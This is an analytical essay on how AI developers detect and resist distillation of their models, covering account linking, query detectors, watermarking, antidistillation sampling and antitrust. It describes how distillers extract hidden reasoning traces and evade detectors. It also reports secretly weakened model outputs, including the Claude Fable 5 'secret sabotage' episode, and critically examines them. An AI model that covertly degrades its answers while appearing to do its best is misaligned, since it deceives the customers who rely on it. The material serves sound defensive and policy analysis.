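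Anthropic also examines the requests themselves, using classifiers (programs that sort requests into categories) trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's capabilities or its hidden reasoning. If Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Reportedly, the two-stage classifier against reasoning extraction has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and accounts that keep trying get tighter limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any such safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but an honest customer whose request is wrongly blocked also pays and gets no answer.

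This kind of monitoring requires Anthropic to process, and sometimes read, what customers write. The September report describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and Anthropic summarised the proposed experiments in its public report. Anthropic had good reason to look at that application, but the same systems also process other people's unpublished work.

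Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their requests. A hospital or a law firm may be unable to use the service without one. But these agreements prevent the developer from checking past requests for misuse. Anthropic lists abuse of them among the ways that state-linked biology researchers evaded its controls, and argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require at least basic data retention.

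### Linking accounts

The February figures show why a developer can't rely on examining one account at a time. Anthropic's counts for the three companies add up to about 16.55 million exchanges, over roughly 24,000 accounts:

$$\frac{16{,}550{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 690 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

A programmer with a coding agent could reach 690 in a few days. If Anthropic had capped each account at half that number, the same campaigns would have needed 48,000 accounts. That would have inconvenienced the distillers but hardly stopped them, since one reseller was already running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

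The average also hides large differences. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, so each must have carried at least 3,400. The September report allows rough daily rates for several later campaigns:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests over ten days | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 13 |
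| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over ten days in June | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 860 |

The Zhipu figure is based on the assumption that the 273 accounts made all 770,609 exchanges Anthropic counted in the extraction pipeline. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have sharply restricted Zhipu and Alibaba without affecting the other two, but it would also have restricted many honest programmers.

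The developer needs to add up the activity of accounts that have the same operator. One way is to treat accounts as points in a network and connect any two that share something, such as a payment card, a device, a proxy server or unusually similar timing. Rare features should count for more than common ones, because two accounts with the same card are probably related, while two on a university's network may belong to unrelated students. The connected accounts form groups, and the combined activity of 200 accounts that each look like a hobbyist's may look like a laboratory's.

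Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts in roughly this way. In the grant application case, it traced the reseller's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts also used. According to SecureWorld, the joint advisory also mentions similar registration details and frequent switching between models.

Linking accounts can implicate legitimate users even when the links are real. Colleagues share an office connection and a company card, and a consultancy may run a separate account for each client. A group built around a reseller's proxies may also include customers who aren't distilling, such as the dating-app studio. Linking also misses related accounts that have nothing visible in common.

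### Finding a campaign from its requests alone

Two papers from 2026 tested whether a developer could detect a campaign in that last case from the text of the requests alone. Both turn each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests on similar subjects get similar numbers.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of 1,500 new requests with batches of past requests from honest customers. They use a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

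$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) + \overline{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{new},\text{old})$$

The terms are the average similarity *k* between pairs of requests within the new batch, within the old batch, and between the two. If both batches cover the same mix of subjects, the total is close to zero. If the new batch contains many requests on an unusual subject, those requests resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, and the total rises. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set by comparing honest batches with one another.

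In tests on fourteen pairs of extraction requests and normal requests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of batches that contained only normal requests. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the requests came from the attacker, 94% of batches when the attacker's share was a tenth, and 59% when it was a twentieth.

In another test, the attacker deliberately chose requests that resembled honest ones. In the hardest setting, with a twentieth of the traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70%. But this also made the attacker's student model worse, and its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 76% to 67%.

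The detector needs clean past traffic for comparison. When attack requests made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference data, it wrongly flagged 63% of honest batches. Such contamination could easily happen in practice, since some campaigns may have been running for months before anyone noticed.

The low error rate in the main test is also probably an underestimate. Most of the "normal" requests came from academic collections such as film reviews and news stories, which are much more uniform than the requests a real developer receives. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of test on WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations. On that data, the monitoring raised false alarms in nearly 12% of weeks and caught 60% of campaigns that asked generated maths questions.

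Khilar, an independent researcher, built a detector that looks for accounts whose requests are unusual in the same way. It first works out how each account's requests differ from the traffic of the previous four weeks, and removes the drift that all the accounts share. Call the remaining difference *y*. The detector then compares each pair of accounts, *a* and *b*:

$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a \rVert \, \lVert y_b \rVert}$$

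This measure is close to 1 when two accounts deviate in the same direction, even if one deviates only slightly. That helps when a distiller mixes ordinary requests into every account, because those requests make the deviation smaller but do not change its direction much. The detector finds the group of accounts that moves together most strongly and compares it with the most unusual groups of honest customers in earlier weeks.

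The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, so no account was busier than an ordinary one. Khilar fixed the detector's design before testing it on 17 weeks of data that had not been used to build it. The detector caught all of the campaigns that drew on a maths dataset. It also caught about half or more of those that had mixed in ordinary requests, depending on the setting, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks or fewer. It missed nearly all of the campaigns built from real users' requests.

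Three of Khilar's other findings count against using such a detector alone.

- It cannot tell distillation from testing. When honest groups ran a standard maths test from 3 or 10 accounts, an earlier version of the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation.
- It fails when the campaign is a small part of the traffic. The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in the successful tests. At 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable, and a real campaign would be a much smaller share than that.
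- It may be unable to detect relays of the kind Moonshot ran, since the requests come from real users. Khilar did not simulate these.

Khilar explains the first problem with a bound. If honest customers behave exactly as a campaign would in a share π of weeks, and the developer accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then no detector that uses only requests can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. For example, if a class or a testing team behaves like a campaign in one week out of five, and the developer tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. To do better, the developer needs other information, such as who paid.

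The requests are more useful when the developer also links accounts. When Khilar gave the detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if the developer had already found them through payment records, it recovered 96–100% of the group. The conditions were favourable, because the detector was also given the campaign's size and its thresholds came from the test data.

The paper also suggests that developers need to act quickly. Khilar trained a very small student model, with 360 million parameters, on the maths campaign's questions and answers. Its score on a school maths test rose by about 9 points after 1,640 exchanges, or one week of the campaign, and by 16 points after 10,000, or about six weeks. So if the developer detected the campaign at the end of the first week, the distiller would already have more than half of the six-week gain. A large model learning agentic work may behave quite differently,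 but the result supports the worry that early exchanges are the most valuable to a distiller.

### How often a flag is right

A detector that makes few errors can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because honest customers far outnumber distillers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent ones. The columns below differ only in the false-alarm rate.

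| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts flagged | 22,800 | 22,800 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 99,760 | 9,976 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 70% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than one in five flagged accounts is fraudulent, and automatic bans would shut out almost 100,000 honest customers. At 0.1%, about seven in ten flagged accounts are fraudulent, but automatic bans would still shut out nearly 10,000 honest customers. In both cases the detector misses 1,200 fraudulent accounts, enough to run a sizeable distillation campaign.

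Anthropic's false-positive rate of under 0.1% doesn't necessarily correspond to the second column, because its classifier blocks requests and the table counts accounts. If a classifier wrongly flagged one honest request in a thousand, at random, a customer who sent 690 requests would have about a 50% chance of at least one flag. Real errors are less evenly spread, so most customers would never see one, but a firm whose work resembles extraction might see them every day. A developer should therefore be slow to ban a customer over a single flagged request.

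A second, independent check makes the flags much more accurate. Suppose the 122,560 accounts flagged at the 1% rate go through another test with the same error rates, based on payment records instead of behaviour. This test flags 21,660 of the fraudulent accounts and only about 1,000 of the honest ones, so about 96% of the remaining flags are correct. But the two tests may not be independent. For example, a software company that runs benchmarks from ten accounts, all paid for with one card, would fail both for innocent reasons.

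### Review, suspension and appeal

Human reviewers can consider things that a score leaves out, such as whether a company has a real product that would explain its traffic, but they are expensive. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 122,560 flags in the first column would take about 20,000 hours, or eleven people working for a year. The 32,776 flags in the second would need about three people. A developer with a poor detector has the greatest need for careful reviews but will be tempted to shorten them.

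SecureWorld points out that a large business customer and a benchmarking project can both look like distillation, and that rules about behaviour can wrongly flag legitimate use or miss real distillation. Human reviewers see the same requests and payment records as the software, so they may repeat its mistakes unless the developer asks the customer for an explanation.

KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous customer complaint posted in November on the technology forum Hacker News. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trained no models. The writer suspected that its automated tests had prompted the accusation, because they sent Claude a set of benchmark questions every time the company changed its AI settings.

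Nobody has confirmed any of this. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message or reply to questions in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. A distiller could also post such a complaint. But the explanation is believable, because repeated benchmark questions set off Khilar's detector.

Even if the story is true, the company can't prove that it hasn't trained a model on Claude's answers. It can show what it does with them, through code, contracts or a demonstration of its product, but none of this rules out a training run somewhere else. A small firm may also struggle to find a lawyer and assemble records in 24 hours, especially if the message arrives on a Friday night. Meanwhile, a suspension may switch off the firm's own product for all its customers.

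A fairer process would depend on the type of evidence. A developer has good reason to act at once when someone is using a stolen card or key, since each hour of delay harms the owner. If a customer's identity checks out but their traffic looks odd, the developer could reduce the account's limits while it asks questions, then have someone who did not make the first decision hear any appeal. This would let some distillers continue at a low rate for a few more days. The developer would also face an awkward choice about how much to explain, because an honest customer needs to know the accusation to answer it, but a distiller could use the same details to avoid detection.

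Developers could also publish how many suspensions customers appeal and how many are reversed. Outsiders would then have some idea of how often honest customers are suspended, which they cannot learn from the number of accounts banned.

### Coming back under a new name

Someone whose account is banned can return through another one. Alibaba still had its second pool, and the joint advisory describes automated systems that switch to another route when a developer blocks one. The developer therefore has to compare new accounts with those it has already closed, using the same payment, device and behavioural links as before. This may wrongly implicate honest new users who inherit something from a banned user, such as a network address or an office.

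Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, and then acts against the whole operation instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. Individual bans show the operator which accounts Anthropic has found and leave the rest running. But the operator can keep using all the accounts while Anthropic gathers evidence. At its average rate, Alibaba would have gained another 11 million exchanges each week.

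Banning accounts quickly could make a large difference. 许 reports that Anthropic now bans some accounts within two hours of their starting an attack. On Alibaba's busiest day, an account made only about 70 exchanges in two hours. If every account had lasted only that long, Alibaba would have had to replace all 3,500 of them twelve times a day, opening 42,000 accounts daily, to keep up the same volume. Few resellers could manage that for long. However, Anthropic has not said what proportion of accounts it catches this quickly, and slower distillers are harder to notice within two hours.

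Khilar's paper also proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, a consistent response would be hard to explain as coincidence. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system between 82% and 98% of the time. It also slows down innocent customers, and a test with twelve weekly periods takes about three months. The test might help confirm that accounts belong together, but it can't show what they are doing.

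Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a narrower claim, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic had by then also changed how Claude protects its reasoning, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of account bans alone, and it cannot include campaigns that Anthropic has not detected. Even a 90% reduction would be large, and it suggests that distillers do not replace everything they lose.

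These defences also cost the developer money, because distillers pay for much of what they take. Anthropic said publicly in October that it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, according to 许. It acknowledged that doing nothing would be easier, and urged other developers and the platforms that sell access to models to build similar defences, since attackers can otherwise move to the least protected model.

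### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many customers buy access to a developer's models through a cloud platform or an aggregator, without opening an account with the developer. The platform then has the customer's name, contract and payment details, while the developer may receive little more than the requests. Anthropic reported in February that resellers spread their fraudulent accounts across its API and third-party cloud platforms.

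Aggregators undermine most of the controls described so far. An aggregator's account always has enterprise-scale throughput because it carries the requests of thousands of people, and the aggregator, not the developer, holds their payment card details. The developer can't ban the account without cutting off all of them, but if it does nothing, one distiller can hide among the rest.

Even a large campaign can be hard to find in that traffic. Lawfare notes that Google reported a 100,000-query attack on Gemini, which a busy platform could handle without anyone noticing the extra volume.

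A fairly simple improvement would be for the platform to attach a code to each customer's requests that stays the same over time but does not reveal the customer's name. The developer could then see that one customer was sending thousands of variations of the same prompt, and ask the platform to investigate and close only that account. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, and these codes would make that much easier.

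Governments could go further and require platforms to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have made American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, check the identities of foreign customers. The draft was written for rented computing infrastructure, on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have covered a business that only passes requests to somebody else's model. A rule against distillation would have to cover such businesses explicitly.

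The main benefit would come from lawful platforms that currently do little to check their customers. A duty that applied to all of them would also stop careful platforms from losing customers to careless ones. Once lawful resellers verified their customers and passed on codes, a developer would have better grounds to close an account whose holder was clearly serving many people without doing either.

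The costs would fall largely on small aggregators and their users. Checking documents is cheap per customer for a large cloud company with the staff and systems in place, but it could be a serious expense for a start-up that sells developers quick access to many models. Each platform would also hold another collection of identity documents that hackers could steal. Lawmakers could limit both problems by requiring checks only above a certain volume of use, though distillers already know how to split their work among small accounts.

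Resellers that run on stolen cards already break the law and would ignore the duty to check customers' identities too. The duty would also do little against a reseller that is itself the distiller. If Anthropic is right about the shell company, MiniMax would have been responsible for checking its own customers' identities while saving their conversations to train its models. Developers and cloud companies would still have to find out who owns the resellers they supply, and an ordinary registration check is unlikely to reveal who owns a company set up to hide its owner.

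## Changing or marking what the model returns

A developer that suspects an account of distillation, but isn't sure, can leave the account running and make the answers it receives less useful for training. The developer can also hide a mark in those answers to help it recognise a model trained on them. And it can withhold some outputs from every customer, which doesn't require identifying the distillers first.

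### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

Most customers lose little when a provider withholds token probabilities, because they only want text, but some honest customers have a use for them. A program that sorts medical records could use the probabilities to send doubtful cases to a person, and researchers can use them to compare models more precisely than text allows.

Reasoning traces are more valuable to a distiller than answers alone, because a student model can learn from them how to reach an answer. Claude, GPT and Gemini models give customers a summary instead, so distillers have tried to extract the original traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the company's name for these hidden traces. OpenAI first saw the activity in early July. The operators manipulated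 interactions with the model to reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Anthropic had already made a similar accusation, that Moonshot had recovered hidden reasoning from Claude.

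OpenAI reported progress on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54% of the time on average with GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. These results cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and distillers will look for others.

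Even perfect protection of the exact trace may not prevent distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a weak model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers that customers can see. They trained small student models on the reconstructions, then used reinforcement learning to train them further on maths problems. These students performed about as well as students trained on the full traces. This worked for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Gemini Flash 3.6 also gave useful summaries, but the researchers had no full Gemini traces to compare them with.

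The reconstructions only had to be good enough to learn from, even if they didn't match the hidden reasoning. So OpenAI's 0.2% measures how well it protects the original traces, and is a weaker measure of how much a distiller can learn from GPT-6.2 Astra. The experiments used student models with about 3 billion parameters, and summaries might be less helpful to a much larger student learning agentic work. But a developer can't remove the useful steps from a proof or a program without also spoiling it for the customer.

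Hiding reasoning also causes problems for people who aren't distilling the model. If a programmer's agent deletes the wrong file, a summary may leave out the step where its reasoning went wrong. Outside researchers who want to check whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour have to rely on the developer's account or study open-weight models. Customers usually pay for the hidden tokens too, and can't check what they were charged for.

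Developers have other reasons to keep traces private. Javaheri and colleagues mention that summaries reportedly stop models from leaking memorised passwords and API keys. A reasonable compromise would be to show summaries to the public and full traces to researchers whose identity the developer has checked, although this would let the developer choose who examines it.

### Answers that make poor training data

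As a more aggressive measure, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This is meant to make the campaign less worthwhile without alerting the distiller to the change.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) worked out one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. At most points in a text, several next words would be acceptable. Their method steers the teacher towards acceptable words that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The developer doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it tests the words on a substitute, called the proxy model.

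Let ℓ be the proxy's error on some task the developer wants to protect, such as maths problems. Ideally, the developer would train the proxy on each possible next word and see how much ℓ rose. With tens of thousands of possible words at every position, this would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead calculate, once, the direction *g* in which a change to the proxy's weights *θ* raises ℓ fastest. They then keep a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance *ε* in that direction. Each word *w* gets a score:

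$$\hat\Delta(w) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(w \mid c) - \log p_{\theta}(w \mid c)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *c* is the text so far. The second copy is slightly worse at maths than the first, so the score is positive for words that the worse copy is more likely to write. The teacher then chooses its next word from adjusted probabilities:

$$\tilde q(w \mid c) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log q(w \mid c)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(w)\right)$$

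The first term keeps the teacher close to what it would normally write, and the second favours words that harm the student. The developer sets the balance with *λ*, and *λ* = 0 gives ordinary answers. Suppose the teacher would write "multiply" with probability 0.6 and "add" with probability 0.3, at a temperature of 1. If *λ*Δ̂ is 0.69 higher for "add", its weight doubles relative to that of "multiply", so the two words become equally likely.

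Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could still solve 70% of the problems while producing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) also describes the student's performance as falling faster than the teacher's when *λ* rises.

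The 70% figure overstates the quality of the altered traces because it measures only final answers. At a mild setting, where the teacher got 82% right, one published trace reads normally, but the answer renames a girl called Betty "Stingy Betty". At a setting where the teacher got about 71% right, the working for a question about a painter's sales begins with "XML-Rpc" and "fiber" repeated down the page, followed by an apology for being unable to help with painting charges, yet the teacher still reached the correct answer. A customer who saw this trace would think the service was broken, and a distiller could discard it.

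*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism and argues for testing whether altered traces are fluent and usable. Other researchers have tried to harm the student with less visible changes. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite the trace after the teacher has produced it. This reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to around 10%, which is close to guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates the changes in the few parts of a trace that most influence the answer, so that the rest stays coherent. This is sensible, since the three agencies say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures.

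A more serious problem is that a distiller can train the student further. Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered traces held the student back at first. But after reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

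Their other experiments suggest why. After distillation, students could solve more problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made correct answers more frequent. A mildly altered trace probably still shows the student enough of the method to get started. These experiments again used small models doing maths, but DeepSeek and other developers already combine distillation with reinforcement learning, so a real distiller is unlikely to stop at distillation.

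Most of these methods alter long reasoning traces, which the leading closed models no longer show. Developers of those models would have to alter the summary or the answer itself, where a strange word or a worse line of code does more harm to a customer. The methods might suit a developer that still publishes full traces, or one that is nearly certain an account is distilling its model and is willing to give that account bad answers. The evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence in them for a developer that returns only summaries.

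### Degrading answers in secret

Some honest customers will receive altered answers. In the earlier example with 0.1% false alarms, about three in ten flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. A suspended customer at least knows it and can appeal, but one who receives slightly worse code may spend days looking for their own mistake.

Altered answers can also harm people who are not distilling the model. If a distiller is using a stolen API key, the key's owner may get altered answers too. When Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude, any altered answer would have gone to those customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Khilar found that ordinary benchmarking can look just like distillation, so an independent laboratory could publish results for a deliberately weakened model without anyone outside the developer knowing.

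Anthropic has already seen how customers react to this. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with invisible safeguards that made it less capable for people working on frontier AI development, such as training pipelines or chip designs, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised two days after the release and abandoned the policy, according to Dent's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026). The safeguards targeted the subject of the work, not fraudulent accounts, so they affected many people who had done nothing suspicious. But customers had the same reason to object as they would to hidden measures against distillation, because they were paying for a model that had secretly been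 made less capable.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main consumer-protection rule in the United States, bans unfair or deceptive practices. Leaving something out can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. AT&T paid $60 million in 2019 to settle the Commission's claim that it had sold "unlimited" data plans without properly disclosing that it slowed down heavy users.

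Selling someone access to a leading model and secretly giving them worse answers looks similar, at least when the customer is honest. The agencies' advisory is not a law and doesn't exempt a developer from section 5. The developer's position would be stronger if its terms clearly said it may limit or alter answers to accounts it suspects of distillation, and if it kept the changes small and reviewed them quickly. A line buried in the terms might not be enough for a customer who reasonably expects correct code. A distiller who opened the account with a stolen identity would have a much weaker complaint.

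Developers also make their own promises. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats it as dishonest for Claude to deliberately give a weakened answer while pretending to do its best. Anthropic could reply that the rule covers Claude's own conduct, not a separate program that alters Claude's output. That distinction is real for an engineer, but it would not reassure a customer, who sees only one answer and can't tell which part of the system weakened it.

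In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". That could equally mean altering the answers given to suspected distillers or summarising the model's reasoning. The defences it described later in the year mostly block requests and close accounts, which customers can at least see. OpenAI lists model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement as the parts of its approach.

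A developer could avoid most of these problems by reducing service openly, for example by telling a suspect customer that the account will get shorter explanations or a less capable model until it passes a check. The main argument for secrecy is that a warned distiller would know to move to another account. But distillers who test the quality of the outputs they collect would probably notice any change large enough to hurt the model they are training, so secrecy may delay them only briefly. Honest customers have no reason to run such tests, so they would put up with the worse service for longer.

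### How a watermark survives training

Marking harms the customer less, because the developer can keep an answer's meaning and change only which of several suitable words it uses. Google, for example, announced in 2024 that it watermarks text from its Gemini app, mainly to help people identify AI-written text.

In one common method, a secret key and the last few tokens select a "green" part of the vocabulary. The selection looks random and changes at every position. The model is then made slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

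Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, asked whether a student picks up this habit. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, with a quarter of the vocabulary green at each position. They then trained students on mixtures of marked and unmarked text, fed each student marked text, and recorded which token it predicted next at each position.

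Suppose that the test scores *N* predictions, *S* of them are green, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is green. A student that has never met the watermark should choose green tokens at the rate *γ*, so the probability that it would reach *S* or more by luck is:

$$p = \sum_{k=S}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\gamma^{k}(1-\gamma)^{N-k}$$

With *γ* = 0.25 and a million predictions, an innocent student should choose about 250,000 green tokens, give or take several hundred. The probability of it choosing at least 252,000, or 25.2%, is about one in 500,000. A developer can therefore detect a tiny preference for green tokens if it can score enough predictions.

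The formula works only if each combination of tokens counts once. The test must also skip combinations that already appear in the text in front of the student, because the student might be copying them. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that false accusations can also arise when the developer writes several versions of a passage and keeps the greenest. The natural next words in that passage will be green unusually often, so an innocent model that predicts natural words well will appear guilty.

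Sander and colleagues found strong evidence that the student had trained on marked text (*p* below 10⁻⁵) even when only 5% of its training text carried the mark. Marking had little effect on the student's average score across four tests, which was 15.8 with no marked text and 15.7 when all of it was marked. A distiller would therefore be unlikely to notice the marking from the student's performance.

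That result requires access to the student's probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model. If the student is closed, the developer has only its text, and the evidence is much weaker. The test is also stronger if the developer has kept the answers it gave to suspect accounts. With 5% of the training text marked, *p* was around 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on one in a thousand of the stored answers, but below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on one in ten. Linking accounts therefore helps with marking too, because it reduces the number of answers the developer has to consider.

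Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, combined the watermark with the idea behind antidistillation sampling. An ordinary watermark boosts every green token equally, including ones that a student would hardly ever write. Their method boosts each token by

$$\Delta(w) = p(w)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[w\ \text{is green}] - G\bigr)$$

where *p* is the proxy's probability for the token and *G* is its total probability for all green tokens. Say that *G* is 0.5 and two green words have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01. Their boosts are 0.15 and 0.005, so nearly all the pressure falls on the likelier word, which the student is also more likely to learn.

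In the most realistic test, with a closed student from a different family than the proxy, this method identified 55% of the students that had trained on marked maths answers. The ordinary watermark identified 24%, with a similar effect on the teacher's performance. Neither method flagged any of 100 students that had not trained on marked answers. That is encouraging, but zero false positives in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be too high for a public accusation based on the test alone.

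At this strength, the mark also reduced the share of problems the teacher solved to 67%, compared with around 80% at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues expect developers to avoid that loss by marking only the answers they give to suspected distillers. A distiller would then have a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the mark became harder to detect as the marked share fell. Rephrasing the text can also weaken watermarks, and reinforcement learning after distillation might weaken them too.

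### What a mark can prove

A positive test shows that text with the developer's mark probably influenced the student model, but not who collected the text or whether they lied to get it. Honest customers publish AI-written answers on websites, where other companies can collect them for training, and SenseTime allegedly bought its Claude transcripts from vendors. A developer that marks every answer with the same key would therefore find its mark in models whose makers never opened an account.

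A separate key for each group of suspect accounts would give better evidence. If a student model overuses the green words from one group's key but not those from the others, some of the answers sent to that group almost certainly reached its training data. A vendor could still have passed them on, so the developer would also need payment and network records to show who was behind the accounts, especially if it wants to go to court. Testing more models also raises the risk of a false accusation. A developer that checks 100 innocent models and accuses any with *p* below 0.01 should expect to accuse one of them.

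Separate keys create a privacy risk. If someone used Claude to help write an anonymous complaint about an employer, the complaint might carry their account's mark, and the developer could then trace it to them. Restricting the keys to suspect accounts, and deleting them if the suspicion proves wrong, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Marking would be most useful for establishing whose outputs went into which model, a point on which the public evidence about the Chinese campaigns is weak. If Anthropic had marked Claude Fable 5's answers from the start, it could test the government's claim about Kimi K3 by looking for the mark, and give outside experts the key to check the result. A match would not show how much Fable contributed. Nor can anyone add a mark to answers that distillers have already collected.

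The developer also can't run the test until the student model has been trained. By then, the company that trained it has the benefit of the data, and if it has released the weights, other people have copies too. Marking can discourage a distiller only if being caught has consequences, such as losing customers or facing a lawsuit.

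## What antitrust law now lets developers tell each other

A developer can take all the measures described so far on its own, using its own records. But distillers use several developers' models at once and can switch between them when one developer's safeguards get in the way, as Zhipu did. Each developer sees only its own part of such a campaign. Developers could see more by comparing what they know, but they are competitors, and US antitrust law restricts the agreements competitors may make with each other.

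### One card, three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C each review any payment card used for more than 20 accounts. A distiller uses one stolen card to open 36 accounts, 12 with each developer, so nobody reviews it. Then the card's owner complains to A, and A closes its 12 accounts. If A doesn't tell B and C about the card, the distiller can keep using the other 24.

| Open accounts | A | B | C | Total |
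|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| A acts alone | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| A shares the card's fingerprint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A tells nobody, the distiller opens six more accounts with each of B and C. They then have 18 each, still below their limit, and the distiller has as many accounts as before. But A could send B and C the card's fingerprint, a code computed from the card number that lets them find the same card without learning the number. They could then close the other 24 accounts that day.

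The developers might have caught the campaign before the complaint if they had added up their counts, since the total of 36 is well over 20. But each would have had to report cards that nobody suspected, including those of honest consultancies that run accounts for clients. Such reports reveal much more about a company's ordinary business than evidence of a known fraud does.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If A wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer could lose three suppliers in a day instead of one.

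### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies both to AI developers.

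The per se rule covers agreements that nearly always harm competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the competitors can't defend it by showing that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by examining the market and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They normally judge exchanges of information this way too, unless the exchange is part of an agreement such as price fixing. Courts are wary of these exchanges because companies that know each other's plans can keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to.

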